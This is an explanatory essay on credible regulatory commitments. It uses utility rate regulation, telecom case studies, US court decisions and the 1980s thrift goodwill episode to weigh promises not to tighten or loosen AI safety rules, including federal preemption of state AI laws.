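# Government promises of stable or lax AI rules, and which kind AI safety needs

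## What it means to bind a government, and in which direction

In some industries, investors cannot recover their money once they have spent it. A company that lays electricity cable under a city cannot dig it up and sell it if business turns bad, and the government can later change the terms on which the company operates. Economists who studied electricity, water and telephone companies concluded that a government often does better in such industries if it limits its own power to change the terms, because investors who expect them to get worse will not build. They call the remedy a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because whoever made it either cannot break it or would suffer for breaking it.

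In the United States, the same reasoning now supports proposals to stop governments from tightening AI rules. The best-known proposal would bar states from regulating AI. A government can also promise not to loosen its safety rules. Whether either promise is wise depends on what the government gives up and what would happen if it broke the promise.

### Sunk investment and hold-up

An investment is sunk to the extent that its owner cannot recover the money by selling the asset or moving it to another use. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, give the clear example of an electricity distributor, whose equipment is worth very little elsewhere because pulling down posts and digging out trenches costs so much. AI investments vary in how sunk they are, since the owner of a data centre can sell the chips but not the electricity already used to train a model.

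A firm builds a plant only if it expects revenue to cover all its costs, including construction. Once the plant is built, the construction money can't be recovered, so the firm keeps running it as long as revenue exceeds operating costs. Spiller and Tommasi point out that even if the firm goes bankrupt, its creditors become the owners, face the same choice and keep the plant running. A government can therefore cut the firm's prices or add obligations far past the point at which nobody would have built the plant, and still have the service.

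Hold-up means worsening an investor's terms after the money is spent and cannot be withdrawn. Economists also use the word for the underinvestment that fear of it causes. In *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, Blackman and Zeckhauser (1992) model hold-up as a game in which the firm builds and the regulator then sets the price. The firm may refuse to build because it knows the regulator can reverse a promise much more easily than the firm can reverse construction. They find that even a regulator who cares only about consumers gains from being able to commit.

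Even an honest regulator may break its promise, because promising a high price is best for consumers before the plant is built, but setting a low one is best for them afterward. *Lobbies, Delegation and the Under-investment Problem in Regulation* (Evans, Levine and Trillas, 2006) therefore treats hold-up as a problem of time inconsistency. The firm may still invest, however. *Price cap regulation with limited commitment* (Bouvard and Jullien, 2025) studies a regulator who can revise a price cap at random times. In one outcome, the firm deliberately builds too little, which gives the regulator a reason to leave the cap alone. In another, periods of high investment and high prices alternate with periods of low prices and shrinking capacity.

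### A worked example

Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a plant that it cannot resell. After running costs it will earn 130 if the government keeps the rules as promised, and 90 if the government later tightens them. Write *p* for the probability that the firm assigns to tightening. Its expected earnings are

130(1 − *p*) + 90*p* = 130 − 40*p*,

which exceeds 100 only if *p* is below 0.75. At *p* = 0.5 the firm expects 110 and builds. At *p* = 0.8 it expects 98 and does not. (A firm that dislikes risk would want a lower *p* than this.) If it builds and the government then tightens, the firm stays open: it has lost 10 on the whole venture, but closing would lose it the full 100.

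The threshold depends on how much the firm would lose if the rules tightened. If tightening left it with 20 instead of 90, it would build only at a *p* below about 0.27. If it could always resell the plant for 100, it would build at any *p*, since it could never end up worse off. In the original case, where tightening leaves the firm with 90, a firm that puts the chance of tightening at 0.3 builds even without a promise. Binding the government then raises the firm's expected earnings by 12 but doesn't lead it to build anything more.

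The firm's calculation is the same whatever the government's reason for tightening the rule. A minister may have wanted cheap electricity before an election. Or the plant may have turned out to do 60 worth of damage to its neighbours, which the stricter rule prevents at a cost to the firm of 40. In the second case, a government that had bound itself would have to let the damage happen. The owner would make a profit of 30 and the neighbours would lose 60, so, leaving aside what customers gain, everyone together would be 30 worse off than if the firm had never built the plant.

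### Four promises that go by the name of stability

People who ask for "regulatory stability" may want different promises, and the differences become clear when new evidence arrives. A government can promise not to tighten its rules, which is a commitment to lax rules if the promise holds whatever anyone later learns about the risk. It can promise not to loosen them, or not to change them at all. Or it can promise procedural stability, which leaves the content of the rules open and limits only how, and on what grounds, the government may change them.

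| Promise | If the risk proves greater than expected | If the risk proves smaller than expected |
|---|---|---|
| No tightening | The government must leave the rules alone | It may loosen |
| No loosening | It may tighten | It must leave the rules alone |
| No change | It must leave the rules alone | It must leave the rules alone |
| Change only by a known procedure | It may tighten, through the procedure | It may loosen, through the procedure |

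Utility law has examples of the last two. Chile's electricity law of 1982, which Spiller and Tommasi cite, requires retail prices to be set using a fixed real return of 10 percent on assets, whatever happens to interest rates. Britain writes a utility's terms into a licence and regulates the procedure for amending the licence.

Spiller and Tommasi argue that tighter limits on whoever holds power make policy less able to adjust to unexpected economic and technological shocks, even when every party would afterwards prefer the adjustment. In the model they draw on, politicians choose rigid rules when their disagreements are large relative to the volatility of the shocks. Early utility regulation fits that condition fairly well, because most of the conflict was over who paid. AI fits it less well because, although political disagreement is wide, the technology also changes very fast, and a rule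 that suits this year's models may be badly wrong for the next ones.

The same logic applies to a promise not to loosen a rule. Suppose a firm spends 100 on equipment to meet a strict safety rule. It earns 130 if its competitors must meet the rule too, and 90 if the government loosens the rule and cheaper rivals undercut it. This firm also invests only if it puts the chance of a change below 0.75. Customers can be in the same position. *The hold-up problem*, from the Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body, reports the economist Biggar's argument that monopolies are regulated because customers sink money into equipment that depends on the monopoly's product, and the monopoly can then exploit that dependence.

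Coalitions that favor regulation and coalitions that oppose it can use the same tools to bind later governments. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, imagine a coalition that has passed strict climate rules and expects to lose power soon. It might create tradable emissions permits, so that permit holders have a stake in keeping the rules, or hand authority to a sympathetic agency. They also quote Fischel and Sykes, who suggest that supporters of regulation could sign long contracts for expensive regulatory services, while opponents could sign contracts that repay companies for the cost of any future rule. The theory of commitment explains how to make a promise hold and how a believed promise affects investment, but it can't determine which promise should hold, because that depends on the harm on each side.

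### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

Passing a law is the obvious way for a government to make a promise, but in Britain and the United States a later legislature can normally repeal it. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." Sanders (2021), in *State Con Law Case of the Week*, pairs this with an older argument from Cicero that repealing a law also repeals any clause in it forbidding the repeal. Sanders calls the rule "mostly correct" for the United States.

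American courts have applied this rule even to minor promises. Ohio "permanently established" Canfield as the seat of its county, but a later legislature moved the seat, and in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) the Supreme Court allowed the move. The Court held that each legislature has the same power to repeal laws as its predecessor had to enact them, because each must be able to do what the circumstances of its own time require. When two statutes conflict and cannot be reconciled, the later one prevails.

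Levinson and Sachs describe the rule against binding later legislatures as the consensus among constitutional theorists. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, think the rule should go. They say a law can protect itself if the clause requiring, say, a two-thirds vote for repeal also covers itself, so that a simple majority can't repeal the clause first and then the rest. They also argue that legislatures have good reasons to want such clauses, such as assuring a firm that the government will not hold it up after it invests. In their view, every statute that lasts until repeal already strikes some balance between stability and flexibility, and some subjects call for more stability than this default gives. The usual reply is that later legislatures know more than earlier ones, and that a binding clause locks in the earlier one's mistakes. Posner and Vermeule accept this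 as a drawback to be weighed case by case. That seems right, but it makes their proposal least attractive where people are learning fastest.

A statute is protected by the difficulty of repealing it. Posner and Vermeule observe that any statute shifts "the burden of inertia" onto later legislatures. To undo a federal law, its opponents need a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Most bills also need sixty votes to end debate in the Senate, as Posner and Vermeule described the rule in 2002. The protection this gives varies widely. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman Act, which capped the federal deficit, and later Congresses overrode the caps several times by ordinary majorities. Social Security, the federal pension programme, has lasted with no more legal protection than those caps had, which Levinson and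 Sachs attribute to the pensioners it turned into a political force. An industry that grows up under light rules can likewise become their best defender.

In Britain even the inertia is weak. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) explains that one party usually controls both the executive and Parliament, so a government that finds a statute inconvenient can change it.

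### Contracts, property, treaties and agencies

When Britain sold its telephone company to private investors in the 1980s, it bound itself by putting the pricing rules into the company's licence. Spiller and Vogelsang argue that this worked because British judges, though they seldom overturned a regulator's decision, had a strong tradition of upholding contracts.

A government bound by a contract can usually still change its policy, but it must pay damages if it does. In the example above, a contract that paid the firm 40 whenever the government tightened would guarantee the firm 130, so it would stop caring about *p*. The government could still tighten if the stricter rule was worth more than 40 to the public. The neighbours who stood to lose 60 would then be protected, and taxpayers would pay the 40. American courts also limit what a government can give up by contract. Levinson and Sachs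 cite *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot bargain away its police power, its general authority to protect public health, safety and morals.

Property rights work in a similar way, through compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and this can extend to regulation that takes so much of an owner's property right that it counts as a "regulatory taking". But Posner and Vermeule note that courts do not treat expectations based on existing statutes as property, so repealing or amending a statute is not in itself a taking. A company that built because the rules were light therefore generally has no claim to compensation if the rules are tightened.

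Treaties bind the United States more firmly under international law than under domestic law. The Senate approves them by a two-thirds vote, and Posner and Vermeule write that Congress cannot cancel the international obligation by ordinary legislation. Within the country, however, a later statute can still override a treaty. One treaty with an American Indian tribe barred anyone from undoing it without the consent of three-quarters of the adult men living on the land. Congress passed a law that violated it, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court declined to strike down the law, calling the matter a political question.

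The last way for a government to bind itself is to hand the decision to somebody else. Detailed legislation may not cover every contingency, so Evans and colleagues consider a government that lets an independent regulator set prices, choosing one somewhat friendlier to the industry than the government itself. Levine and Rickman (2003), in *Price Regulation, Investment and the Commitment Problem*, suggest this might work because a government can commit to a type of regulator more easily than to a policy, since candidates have track records and regulators serve fixed terms. Investment rises, but Evans and colleagues warn that consumers pay higher prices, which may outweigh the gain.

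Delegation of this kind binds a government only while politicians leave the regulator in post, and regulators in the United States now have less protection from dismissal. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, serve staggered seven-year terms, and for decades a president could remove them only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that presidents may now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The Court dealt with the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in a separate decision the same day. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the majority reasoned that the commission exercises executive power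 and so must answer to the president. The same reasoning would probably apply to a new AI regulator with similar powers. Investors could then rely on its assurances only as far as they trusted the sitting president.

### Preemption, or binding somebody else

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state law on the same matter. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so a state legislature cannot undo the override. Only Congress can lift it, unless a court finds the federal law invalid or narrower than its supporters hoped. A federal moratorium, which bans making or enforcing a kind of rule for a stated period, would therefore bind the states firmly.

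The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would have been an ordinary statute, so only the difficulty of passing a repeal would have held Congress to it. The ban would have lapsed after ten years if nobody acted, but a later Congress could have lifted it in the second year or enacted federal rules stricter than any state's.

The difference can still determine whether an investor goes ahead. Suppose the firm in the example sees a 0.6 chance that its state will tighten its rules and a 0.4 chance that Congress will, treats the two as independent, and expects to earn 90 if either happens. The chance that at least one tightens is then 0.76, just over the threshold, so the firm stays out. Preemption removes the state risk, which lowers the chance of tightening to 0.4 and raises expected earnings from 99.6 to 114, so the firm invests. If it had put the federal risk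 alone at 0.8, it would have stayed out even with preemption.

A government that binds itself gives up some of its own freedom to respond to bad news. When Congress preempts state law, the states lose that freedom instead, and Congress can keep all of its own without using it. Preemption can stop states from loosening their rules just as firmly as it can stop them from tightening them. Floor preemption, for example, overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones standing.

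## How utility regulation protects investors, and what that costs

American states attract private investment in power stations and gas pipes by offering investors a return, which customers pay through their bills. An investor-owned utility receives a local monopoly, and in exchange a state commission decides what it may charge. About three-quarters of US customers buy from such utilities, according to *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025), a study of four decades of commission decisions. This system has never fully protected investors, and customers have paid a good deal for the protection it does provide.

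### How a commission sets prices

A company that wants new prices opens a "rate case". The commission takes the costs of a single year, decides which of them were reasonable, and lets the company collect

operating costs + (rate base × allowed rate of return).

Operating costs include fuel, wages and depreciation, which is the yearly instalment by which customers pay back the cost of a plant. The rate base is the capital the company has invested in its plants and network and not yet recovered. The allowed return covers the interest on the company's debt and leaves a profit for shareholders. Economists call this system rate-of-return regulation.

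Suppose a utility has running costs of $275 million a year and a rate base of $1 billion, which customers pay back over 40 years at $25 million a year. If regulators allow an 8 percent return on the rate base, the utility can collect 275 + 25 + 80 = $380 million in the first year. If it sells 4 billion kilowatt-hours, customers pay 9.5 cents for each.

Suppose the commission concludes that mismanagement added $200 million to the cost of a new plant, and refuses to let the company recover that sum, which is called a cost disallowance. The rate base falls to $800 million, the return to $64 million and the yearly repayment to $20 million, so the company may collect only $359 million, or just under 9 cents a kilowatt-hour. Customers save $21 million in the first year. Lenders have first claim on what the company earns, so the $200 million loss falls on shareholders. US utilities typically raise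 about half their capital from each group, so shareholders who had put in $500 million would lose 40 percent of it.

The commission can also split the loss by letting the company recover the $200 million in ten yearly instalments, with no return on the unpaid balance. Because money that arrives later is worth less, those instalments are worth about $134 million at the start.

| What the commission does with the $200 million | What customers pay | Worth to investors, at 8 percent |
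|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in the rate base | Depreciation and a return, over 40 years | $200 million |
| Allows recovery without a return | $20 million a year for ten years | About $134 million |
| Disallows it | Nothing | Nothing |

Commissions have used two tests to decide which costs utilities can charge to customers. Under the prudence test, they allow a cost if managers acted sensibly on what they knew when they made the decision. Under the "used and useful" test, they allow the cost of a plant only if it is serving customers now. If demand collapses while a careful company is building a plant, the company can pass the first test and fail the second, so customers would pay for the plant under the prudence test but investors would bear the loss under "used and useful".

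### What the Constitution guarantees

The constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes also covers prices, because a commission could in effect take a power plant by setting the price of its electricity too low. Courts therefore had to decide how low a price could go. From 1898 the Supreme Court required a fair return on the present value of a company's assets. Justice Louis Brandeis objected that nobody could measure that value. Power plants rarely change hands, so they have no market price, and their value can't be calculated from their earnings because those depend on the price the commission is about to set.

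The U.S. Supreme Court gave up the old rule in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). The commission had ordered Hope, a West Virginia gas company owned by Standard Oil, to cut its charges by at least $3.6 million a year. It started from what Hope had actually spent, subtracted depreciation and the gas already used up, and after some adjustments reached a rate base of $33.7 million. At an allowed return of 6.5 percent, Hope could earn about $2.2 million a year. Hope estimated that rebuilding its property would cost $97 million, and it argued for a rate base of $66 million and a return of at least 8 percent, which would have given it about $5.3 million a year.

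The Court upheld the commission. It noted that on Hope's preferred rate base, the company would have earned an average of only 3.27 percent from 1937 to 1940. Yet Hope had asked for no price increase in those years, had kept its property in good order, and was earning about 9 percent on the money actually invested. The Court held that judges should look at the total effect of a price order and leave the method to the commission. Investors should be able to expect a return similar to that on other investments with the same risk, and high enough for the company to keep its credit and attract new capital. A company that challenges an order has to show that the order's consequences are unreasonable.

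The nuclear building programme tested how much this protected investors. In the 1960s utilities expected electricity sales to keep doubling every decade. Goldsmith (1989), in *Utility Rates and "Takings"*, describes plans for more than a thousand large power plants by 1990, half of them nuclear. But in the 1970s costs rose, sales grew less than expected, and the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania damaged confidence in nuclear power. Companies abandoned scores of nuclear plants mid-construction.

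The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989) arose from a venture that Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power joined in 1967 to build seven nuclear units. The partners cancelled four of them in 1980, after Duquesne had spent about $35 million on those four and Pennsylvania Power nearly $10 million. The state commission found that the companies had acted prudently at every stage and let them recover the money over ten years. Duquesne would receive $3.5 million a year, worth only about $20 million in total when discounted at the return the commission allowed on its other capital. But shortly before Duquesne's case at the commission closed, the legislature barred electric utilities from charging customers for a plant until it was used and useful. The state's highest court interpreted the law as forbidding even the instalments.

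The companies had spent the money under one rule and lost it when the rule changed, which is what investors in such industries fear. The Supreme Court still ruled against them. Following *Hope*, it considered the price order as a whole. Duquesne still had a rate base of nearly $1.8 billion and an allowed return of 16.14 percent on shareholders' money, and losing the instalments cut its yearly revenue by only 0.4 percent. Nobody had argued that this threatened the companies' finances or their ability to raise capital. The Court also rejected the argument that the legislature had interfered with the commission's work, because the commission was essentially an arm of the legislature.

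The decision left investors some protection. The Court warned that a state would raise "serious constitutional questions" if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors bore the losses on bad plants and never received the gains on good ones. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two colleagues, added that courts judging whether a return is fair may have to count all the money a company prudently spent. In 1985, too late to help Duquesne, Pennsylvania's legislature again allowed the commission to let companies recover prudent spending on cancelled plants.

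Both cases were about prices, and neither decision stops a government from tightening the rules on how a company operates. In *Hope* the Court said that regulation can reduce the value of property and still be valid. The Pennsylvania law made an exception for spending needed to improve safety at existing plants, which companies could charge to customers before the work was finished. A state could therefore demand a safer plant and still protect investors. AI companies set their own prices in a market, so a regulator that imposed a stricter safety rule on them could not cover the cost this way.

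### Why customers can gain from protecting investors

Blackman and Zeckhauser use a numerical example of their game between a company and a regulator to show how much customers lose if the regulator cannot commit. A plant costs 700 to build and 10 for each unit it produces, and the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price. At a price of about 18.6, the company just covers all its costs. Customers then gain 3,313, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay.

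Once the plant exists, the regulator can cut the price to 10, the cost of producing one more unit. Customers then gain 4,050, which is 737 more than they would at a price that also covers construction, and the company loses the 700 it spent building the plant. A company that expects this won't build, so customers lose the 3,313 they would have gained if the regulator could have committed to the higher price.

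A regulator who cannot make a binding promise serves customers better if she favours the company. Even if she cared only about profit and set the monopoly price of 55, customers would still gain about 1,012. Her sympathies hardly matter if she can make a binding promise, because even a consumer advocate would promise a price of 18.6.

The result depends on Blackman and Zeckhauser's explicit assumption that the plant is worth building. In the Pennsylvania case, building had been a reasonable bet in 1967 but was a bad one by 1980. A promise to pay whatever happens would have made customers buy four nuclear plants they did not need. The game also treats price as the only thing in dispute and leaves out any harm the plant might do to other people. It supports a promise to repay useful investment, but not a promise to leave safety rules alone.

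Utilities invested for decades without any firm promise about future prices. Blackman and Zeckhauser think the main reason was that customers kept needing new plants. A commission that cheated investors would have to ask them for money again in a few years, and the investors would refuse or charge more. This deterrent works only while demand grows. By the 1980s many utilities had more capacity than they could use, and new plants cost much more than old ones. Commissions could then disallow costs without needing fresh capital for years, while customers were complaining about rising bills.

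Commissions also allowed higher returns in good years to make up for low returns in bad ones. Between 1976 and 1980, when household electricity prices rose by 11.5 percent a year, utilities earned a real return of −3.4 percent on new plant. From 1982 to 1987, prices rose by only 3.9 percent a year, and the real return was 6.0 percent. Gas companies also gained when costs fell. Between 1984 and 1987, the wholesale price of gas fell by $1.08 per thousand cubic feet, but the price households paid fell by only 58 cents. The companies kept about $4.9 billion of the difference over three years. Commissions can repay investors this way without attracting much attention, because customers protest at large increases but seldom notice when a price should have fallen further.

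This arrangement is clumsy, because prices stay too low when electricity is expensive to produce and too high when it is cheap. Blackman and Zeckhauser prefer remedies that reduce the temptation to break a promise. Utilities could build small plants often instead of one huge plant. Each disallowance would then save customers less, and the company would need new money sooner. Commissions could approve a plan, or the result of an auction for power supply, before anyone spends the money. But with early approval, the commission has to rely on the company's own information, and once the commission has agreed to pay for a plant, the company has less reason to keep costs down.

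They also say customers should make no binding promise to a company that is not sinking any capital, because the promise would bring customers nothing and leave the company free to exploit them.

### Telephone companies in five countries

American commissions have wide discretion because other institutions limit how they use it. Courts review their orders, and legislatures find it hard to pass new laws. Where such limits are weak, a government that wants private investment may have to fix its promise in much more detail. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that companies could perform well under very different pricing rules, provided something stopped officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, long-term investment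 did not take place. Spiller and Tommasi conclude that the details of a pricing formula matter only once such restraints are working.

In Britain the restraint was the company's licence, which judges would uphold as a contract. Spiller and Vogelsang add that the telephone regulator could not amend the licence alone if the company objected. It had to persuade the competition authority that the change served the public, and a minister could block it. The regulator could still adjust prices when the formula came up for review, so the licence gave investors security without making every term permanent.

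Chile put its promise into a statute that set out in detail how to calculate telephone prices, based on the costs of an imaginary efficient company, leaving officials little to decide. A detailed law protects investors only if it is hard to change. After Chile returned to elected government in 1990, any amendment needed the agreement of the president and both chambers of Congress, which no single party controlled. The same approach would have done little to protect investors in Britain, where a government with a majority could have rewritten the law within months.

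Jamaica inherited a British-style parliament, but in the 1960s it set up a commission on the American model, with broad powers to decide what a fair price was. This model gave investors little protection in Jamaica, because the government could pass a new law if a court ruled against it, so the right to appeal against the commission was worth little. The private telecommunications company fell out with the commission over prices, and the government bought it in 1975. Spiller and Sampson (2012), in *Telecommunications regulation in Jamaica*, recount how the country tried both public and private ownership before settling on private ownership in the late 1980s.

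The new arrangement left officials almost no discretion. A 25-year licence gave the telephone company a monopoly and entitled it to earn between 17.5 and 20 percent a year after tax on shareholders' money, with prices adjusting to meet that target. Investment and service improved. Critics objected to the monopoly, the constant price changes and a return that many thought too high. Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, accept that the system was only "second-best" but defend it as a practical response to Jamaica's institutions. When the government decided in the late 1990s to introduce competition, the licence's rigidity meant that it had to negotiate with the company to end the monopoly early.

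The governments of Argentina and the Philippines were less restrained. Argentina's president sold the state telephone company in 1990 largely by decree, while he was also adding judges to the Supreme Court. The buyers could charge high prices at the start and faced no competition for several years, which let them recover their money quickly. Within about a year, a new anti-inflation law had overridden the promise to raise telephone prices in line with inflation. In the Philippines, the main telephone company was privately owned, and how the government treated it depended on how well its owners got on with the president. The company expanded when they had friends in power and otherwise held back.

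Five countries are too few to separate the effect of courts and legislatures from that of debt crises or new technology, all of which changed during these years. The comparison still gives a plausible reason for rigid promises. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, a World Bank account of the same five studies, describes a tension between keeping rules stable and responding to new circumstances. A country whose institutions already restrain officials can leave them some discretion. Other countries may have to choose between a rigid rule and no private investment, and Levy and Spiller conclude that public ownership is sometimes the only feasible option.

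By this reasoning, the United States needs rigid promises less than Jamaica did, although the president's new power to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies weakens one federal limit on arbitrary action. Anyone who wants to bind American regulators for ten years therefore has to explain why the existing limits are not enough.

### Whether disallowances frightened other investors

The American nuclear disallowances test whether investors retreat when a regulator acts against one of them. Blackman and Zeckhauser cite a 1987 government estimate that disallowances on nuclear plants would reach $5–6 billion, about 6 percent of what utilities had invested in such plants since 1974. *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior* (Lyon and Mayo, 2005) puts the final sum much higher, at about $19 billion for the electricity industry.

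Lyon and Mayo followed 132 utilities from 1970 to 1991. They looked at how a disallowance affected other utilities in the same state, which answered to the same commission but had kept their own money. They could have learned little from the penalized company alone, because a company that has just lost several hundred million dollars has less to spend, and its managers may have shown that they can't run a large project. The other utilities should have become more cautious if the disallowance showed that the commission was willing to seize sunk capital, but not if investors saw it as a penalty for one badly run project.

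Other utilities generally did not cut their investment after their commission disallowed another company's costs, but those that operated nuclear plants did. Most of the industry thus seems to have read the disallowances as judgments on particular projects, while nuclear operators saw them as a threat to themselves.

This evidence has limits. Utilities have a legal duty to supply their customers, so even a worried company may have to keep building. A disallowance in one state might also have alarmed investors across the country, which a comparison between states would miss. The nuclear companies may have been responding to the declining prospects of nuclear power as well as to their commission. Still, if hold-up were as powerful as the simple theory predicts, $19 billion of disallowances should have had a clearer effect on investment.

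There is also a theoretical reason why investors might tolerate some disallowances. Gilbert and Newbery (1994), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, model repeated dealings between a utility and a regulator under unpredictable demand. The regulator is tempted to underpay for existing plants, as in Blackman and Zeckhauser's game. But guaranteeing a return on everything the utility builds lets it profit from plants that nobody needs.

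Suppose a company can raise capital at 8 percent and the commission allows it to earn 9. With a guarantee, each $100 million of idle plant earns the company $1 million a year above its cost of capital, and customers pay for the plant too. If the commission can refuse to let it charge customers for idle plant, the company could lose the whole $100 million, so it has to consider whether customers will want the electricity before it builds. If the commission abuses this power by refusing charges for useful plants too, the company can stop building, and that threat gives the commission a reason to be fair.

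Investors will accept this risk if the plants that succeed pay enough to cover those that fail. For example, if capital costs 8 percent, plants last indefinitely, and one plant in ten turns out to be useless and earns nothing, the other nine must earn about 8.9 percent, since 0.9 × 8.9 is roughly 8. The Supreme Court assumed in *Duquesne* that Pennsylvania's commission made such an adjustment. A state can therefore attract investment and keep its freedom to disallow costs, as long as it lets investors earn a slightly higher return.

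### What customers pay for the protection

American regulators appear to have allowed utility shareholders returns well above what they required. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis collected the price decisions for all major US electricity and gas utilities and compared the returns that commissions allowed with the returns shareholders would have required. Required returns can't be observed directly, so they estimated them with a standard financial model that relates the return on a share to its risk. Over the past three decades, allowed returns exceeded these estimates by one to five percentage points, depending on the assumptions. Comparisons with bond yields and with British regulators' decisions also pointed to a large excess.

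In the version they published in 2026, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis put the average cost of the excess to US consumers at about $7 billion a year. Their 2025 version gives a range of $3–11 billion, in 2019 dollars, with more than four-fifths of it from electricity. In the example at the start of this section, a return two percentage points too high on $500 million of shareholders' money would cost customers $10 million a year for as long as the excess lasted. That is nearly half of what they saved in the first year from the $200 million disallowance.

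The risk of disallowance seems too small to explain the excess. A premium of one percentage point would be fair if shareholders expected to lose about 1 percent of their capital to disallowances every year. Duquesne's cancelled plants made up 1.9 percent of its rate base. Even if shareholders supplied only half the capital and bore the whole loss, they lost about 4 percent of their money once, which four years of a one-point premium would have covered. Companies with larger failed plants lost more, but the industry's overall risk does not seem to have changed much, since Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found little movement in utilities' credit ratings over the period.

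Part of the explanation is that the utility controls when its price is reopened, so a procedure that looks neutral on paper works in its favour. When interest rates rise, the utility quickly asks for a new rate case and a higher return. When they fall, it has good reason to wait, because the old return stays in force. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that rate cases lasted longer when the existing return was favourable to the company, and that allowed returns adjusted faster when capital costs rose than when they fell. From 2008 to 2022, when interest rates were very low, allowed returns fell much less than the cost of capital did.

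Commissions seem to have done little to correct this. Many have few staff with financial training, and they tend to round allowed returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a percentage point can be worth millions of dollars. They approved lower returns in fully litigated cases, though this is only a correlation. There is some evidence that they were more generous when wholesale energy costs were falling and customers were less likely to notice, which fits Blackman and Zeckhauser's account of the 1980s.

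A utility that earns more on capital than the capital costs also has a reason to own more of it, a problem the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in 1962. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that each extra percentage point of return is associated with 2–4 percent more capital. But most of the $7 billion comes from overpaying for capital that utilities would have owned anyway. Some of the extra building may also be useful, because other obstacles, such as slow permits, hold back investment in power lines.

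One possible remedy is a rule that automatically raises or lowers the allowed return as capital costs change. Investors would still know how the commission would treat them, because it would have committed to a procedure, and customers would benefit from a fall in interest rates without waiting for the company to ask for a rate case.

Economists have studied the early twentieth century to find out whether regulation designed to protect investors led to more building. Before about 1907, most electricity companies operated under franchises from city governments. By around 1920, nearly every state had moved them under a state commission. *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, an article on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, gives two explanations for the change. In one, corrupt city governments threatened to take advantage of companies that had already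 built their plants, and state commissions offered those companies protection. In the other, the companies captured the commissions and used them to keep prices high.

The evidence on prices fits either explanation. An earlier study by Gregg Jarrell found that electricity prices fell more slowly in states that adopted regulation early. Companies might have used the extra money to build, now that it was safe, or kept it as profit. The timing of regulation seems to favor the first explanation. Christopher Knittel found that states with capacity shortages tended to adopt regulation sooner, which suggests they wanted more investment. John Neufeld found that states with more capacity per person, and so more existing investment to protect, also tended to adopt it sooner.

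In *Capture or contract?*, Lyon and Wilson (2012) tested the two explanations by looking at what companies built between 1902 and 1937. If state commissions had relieved investors of a real fear, construction should have sped up once the commissions took over. It slowed down instead, even after accounting for each state's existing capacity per person. According to Knowledge Problem, Lyon and Wilson concluded that the companies' influence over the commissions outweighed any protection investors gained. The data for those years are limited, and slower construction in a state does not prove that its commission was captured. But states that moved utilities under commissions in the hope of more power stations do not appear to have got them.

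## Earlier federal promises of light rules for savings banks, spaceflight and the internet

Outside the utility sector, the federal government has promised light rules to several industries. In the 1980s, regulators relaxed capital rules for investors who took over failing savings banks. Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access in 1998, and in 2004 it barred a federal agency from writing most safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft. The savings banks had contracts that courts would enforce, but Congress overrode them within eight years. The internet and space companies had only statutes, which Congress could repeal but has kept renewing.

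### Savings banks and supervisory goodwill

Savings banks, or thrifts, take deposits and lend the money to people buying houses. When interest rates rose in the late 1970s, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages, and about 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. A federal insurer had guaranteed the deposits, but by 1985 its reserves had fallen to $4.55 billion, and regulators estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion.

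The regulators therefore looked for healthy banks and outside investors to take over failing thrifts. A bank must hold a minimum amount of capital, the margin by which its assets exceed its debts, so that losses fall on its owners before depositors. Taking over an insolvent thrift would normally use up the buyer's capital, so the regulators let the buyer record the thrift's shortfall as an asset, "supervisory goodwill", and count it toward the minimum, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996) describes.

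Suppose a failed thrift owes depositors $100 million and holds mortgages that would sell for $80 million. The buyer records $20 million of goodwill, which closes the gap on its balance sheet. It can then write off the goodwill over as long as 40 years, at $0.5 million a year. Borrowers repay their mortgages in full, so the buyer also records the rise from $80 million to $100 million as income over about seven years, at nearly $2.9 million a year. Together the two entries add about $2.4 million a year to its reported profit for those seven years. If both ran over seven years, they would cancel out. In 1983 the body that sets American accounting standards ruled out this mismatch for thrift takeovers, so buyers who wanted it had good reason to get the regulators' agreement in writing.

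Glendale Federal, a profitable California thrift with a net worth of $277 million, took over a Florida thrift in 1981 whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the goodwill, Glendale would have been insolvent by about $460 million on the day of the merger. The government avoided closing the Florida thrift, which would have required about $1.8 billion in cash. It could have expected to recover only $1 billion of that.

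The arrangement saved the government cash but exposed it to larger losses later. Capital rules are meant to protect depositors and the insurer, but a merged bank that failed could not use this kind of goodwill to repay anyone. One congressman called the goodwill a "shadowy" concept. By 1988 the insurer was insolvent by more than $50 billion, though bad lending and other relaxed rules also contributed.

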